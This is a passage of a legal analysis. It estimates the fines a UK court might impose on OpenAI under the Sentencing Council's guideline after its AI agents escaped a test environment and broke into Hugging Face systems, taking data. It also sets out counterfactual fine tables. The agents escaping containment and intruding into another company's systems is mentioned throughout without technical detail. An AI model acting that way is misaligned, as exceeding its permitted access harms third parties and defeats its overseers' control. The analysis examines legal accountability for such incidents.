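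Past fines are not much help in choosing a higher figure. Gough Square Chambers, a group of barristers, gives the example of Tesco, which was fined £7.5 million in 2021 for selling unsafe food when its turnover was about £50 billion. That was 0.015 per cent of turnover, and the same percentage would be only £1.5 million for a company with a turnover of £10 billion.

The court would also consider aggravating and mitigating factors. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents' involvement on the day it found the evidence, announced it publicly the next day and let outside researchers examine the agents' records. Those steps would count in its favour, as would its repairs and any lack of relevant convictions. At least eight other states are suing it over harm from its chatbots, but those unproved claims would not count as convictions.

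If California proved that OpenAI had obstructed investigators, the company would lose much of its credit for cooperation and the fine could rise. The court could not count the June alert both as grounds for high culpability and as an aggravating factor.

Under the Sentencing Council's current guideline, *Organisations*, any costs OpenAI had avoided would normally raise the fine. But the main benefit of restarting the tests quickly may have been time, and it would be difficult to estimate the monetary value of developing a model a few weeks sooner. California alleges that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety. If proved, this would support a higher fine but would not establish how much higher it should be.

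If these factors balance out and the court settles on a fine of £4 million, a guilty plea at the first opportunity would reduce it by a third, to about £2.7 million.

### Changing one fact at a time

The hypothetical cases below all start from high culpability, harm category 2 and £1.1 million, before any adjustment for a very large organisation.

Suppose the agents had disabled a hospital's computers instead of breaking into Hugging Face, and a patient had died. The harm table works as intended here and puts death at level A. But a court would probably think it unlikely that agents escaping from this test would kill someone, and a low likelihood gives category 3. The death then justifies moving up to category 2, where the starting point is £1.1 million, the same as for the stolen data.

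A court would probably go higher. In Whirlpool's case, the Court of Appeal went to the top of the next category's range because a man had died. The same approach here gives £2.9 million. If prosecutors could also prove a gross failure in how senior management organised the work, they could charge corporate manslaughter, for which a large organisation's fine starts at £5 million or £7.5 million. That would be hard to prove from the published facts, which are more about the decisions of on-call staff than those of senior managers.

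**A customer runs the agents.** Suppose a security firm with £8 million in turnover had rented the agents, run the same tests and missed the same warnings. Its culpability would still be high, but the table for small organisations gives a starting point of £100,000. A customer with £60 million in turnover would start at £1.1 million, the same as OpenAI, so the reduction comes entirely from the smaller firm's size, not its role as a customer.

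The customer's role matters if it changes what the customer could have known. If OpenAI had not told the small firm about the earlier escapes, and the firm had taken reasonable care to isolate the agents, the firm might have low culpability and a starting point of £9,000, or it might not be guilty at all. OpenAI could then face a separate case for failing to warn its customer.

The real case involved warnings, but different warnings could change the penalty. If an engineer had told senior managers in writing on 6 July that the agents would escape again, and the managers had restarted the tests without replying, culpability could be very high, making the starting point £2 million. If there had been no earlier escapes or alerts, culpability would probably be low and the starting point £100,000.

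| Change | Starting point or adjusted figure | Compared with £1.1m |
|---|---|---|
| A patient dies, using the table alone | £1.1m | No change |
| A patient dies, with an increase like Whirlpool's | £2.9m | 2.6 times as high |
| A patient dies and the offence is corporate manslaughter | £5m or £7.5m | 4.5 or 6.8 times as high |
| A small customer makes the same mistakes | £100,000 | One eleventh |
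| Senior managers ignore a written warning | £2m | 1.8 times as high |
| There is no warning at all | £100,000 | One eleventh |

Replacing OpenAI with a small customer changes the fine the most. In the table, removing the warnings has an equal effect, but the table leaves out the increase that only OpenAI would face as a very large organisation. If a court doubled OpenAI's fine to £2.2 million, the small customer's would be £100,000, one twenty-second as much, for the same mistakes and the same harm.

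This result is reasonable if fines are meant to burden each offender about equally, but it would be a poor one if a large developer could have small firms run its riskiest tests. The court would then need to determine who really controlled the tests, and the guideline has no step for that.

### Judgements that the guideline leaves to the court

The invented facts change the figure less than some of the judgements needed to grade the real ones. Each row below changes one judgement and leaves the others as they were:

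| Judgement | Alternatives | Resulting figures |
|---|---|---|
| How serious is stolen data? | Level C or level B | £540,000 or £1.1m |
| How likely was the harm? | Low, medium or high | £540,000, £1.1m or £2.4m |
| How far did OpenAI fall short? | Medium or high culpability | £600,000 or £1.1m |
| How much should its size add? | Double the figure, or charge an equal share of turnover | £2.2m or £220m |

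The guideline gives examples that help a court decide how far OpenAI fell short, but offers much less help with the other three judgements. Likelihood would be especially hard to assess, because engineers have little experience of how often agents escape from a test like this one.

The effects of these choices also compound. A judge who chose level C, medium likelihood, and medium culpability would start at £300,000, after moving up one harm category for the actual harm. Another who chose level B, high likelihood, and high culpability would start at £2.4 million. Both could defend their choices on the published facts, but the second starting point would be eight times the first, before either judge had considered OpenAI's size.
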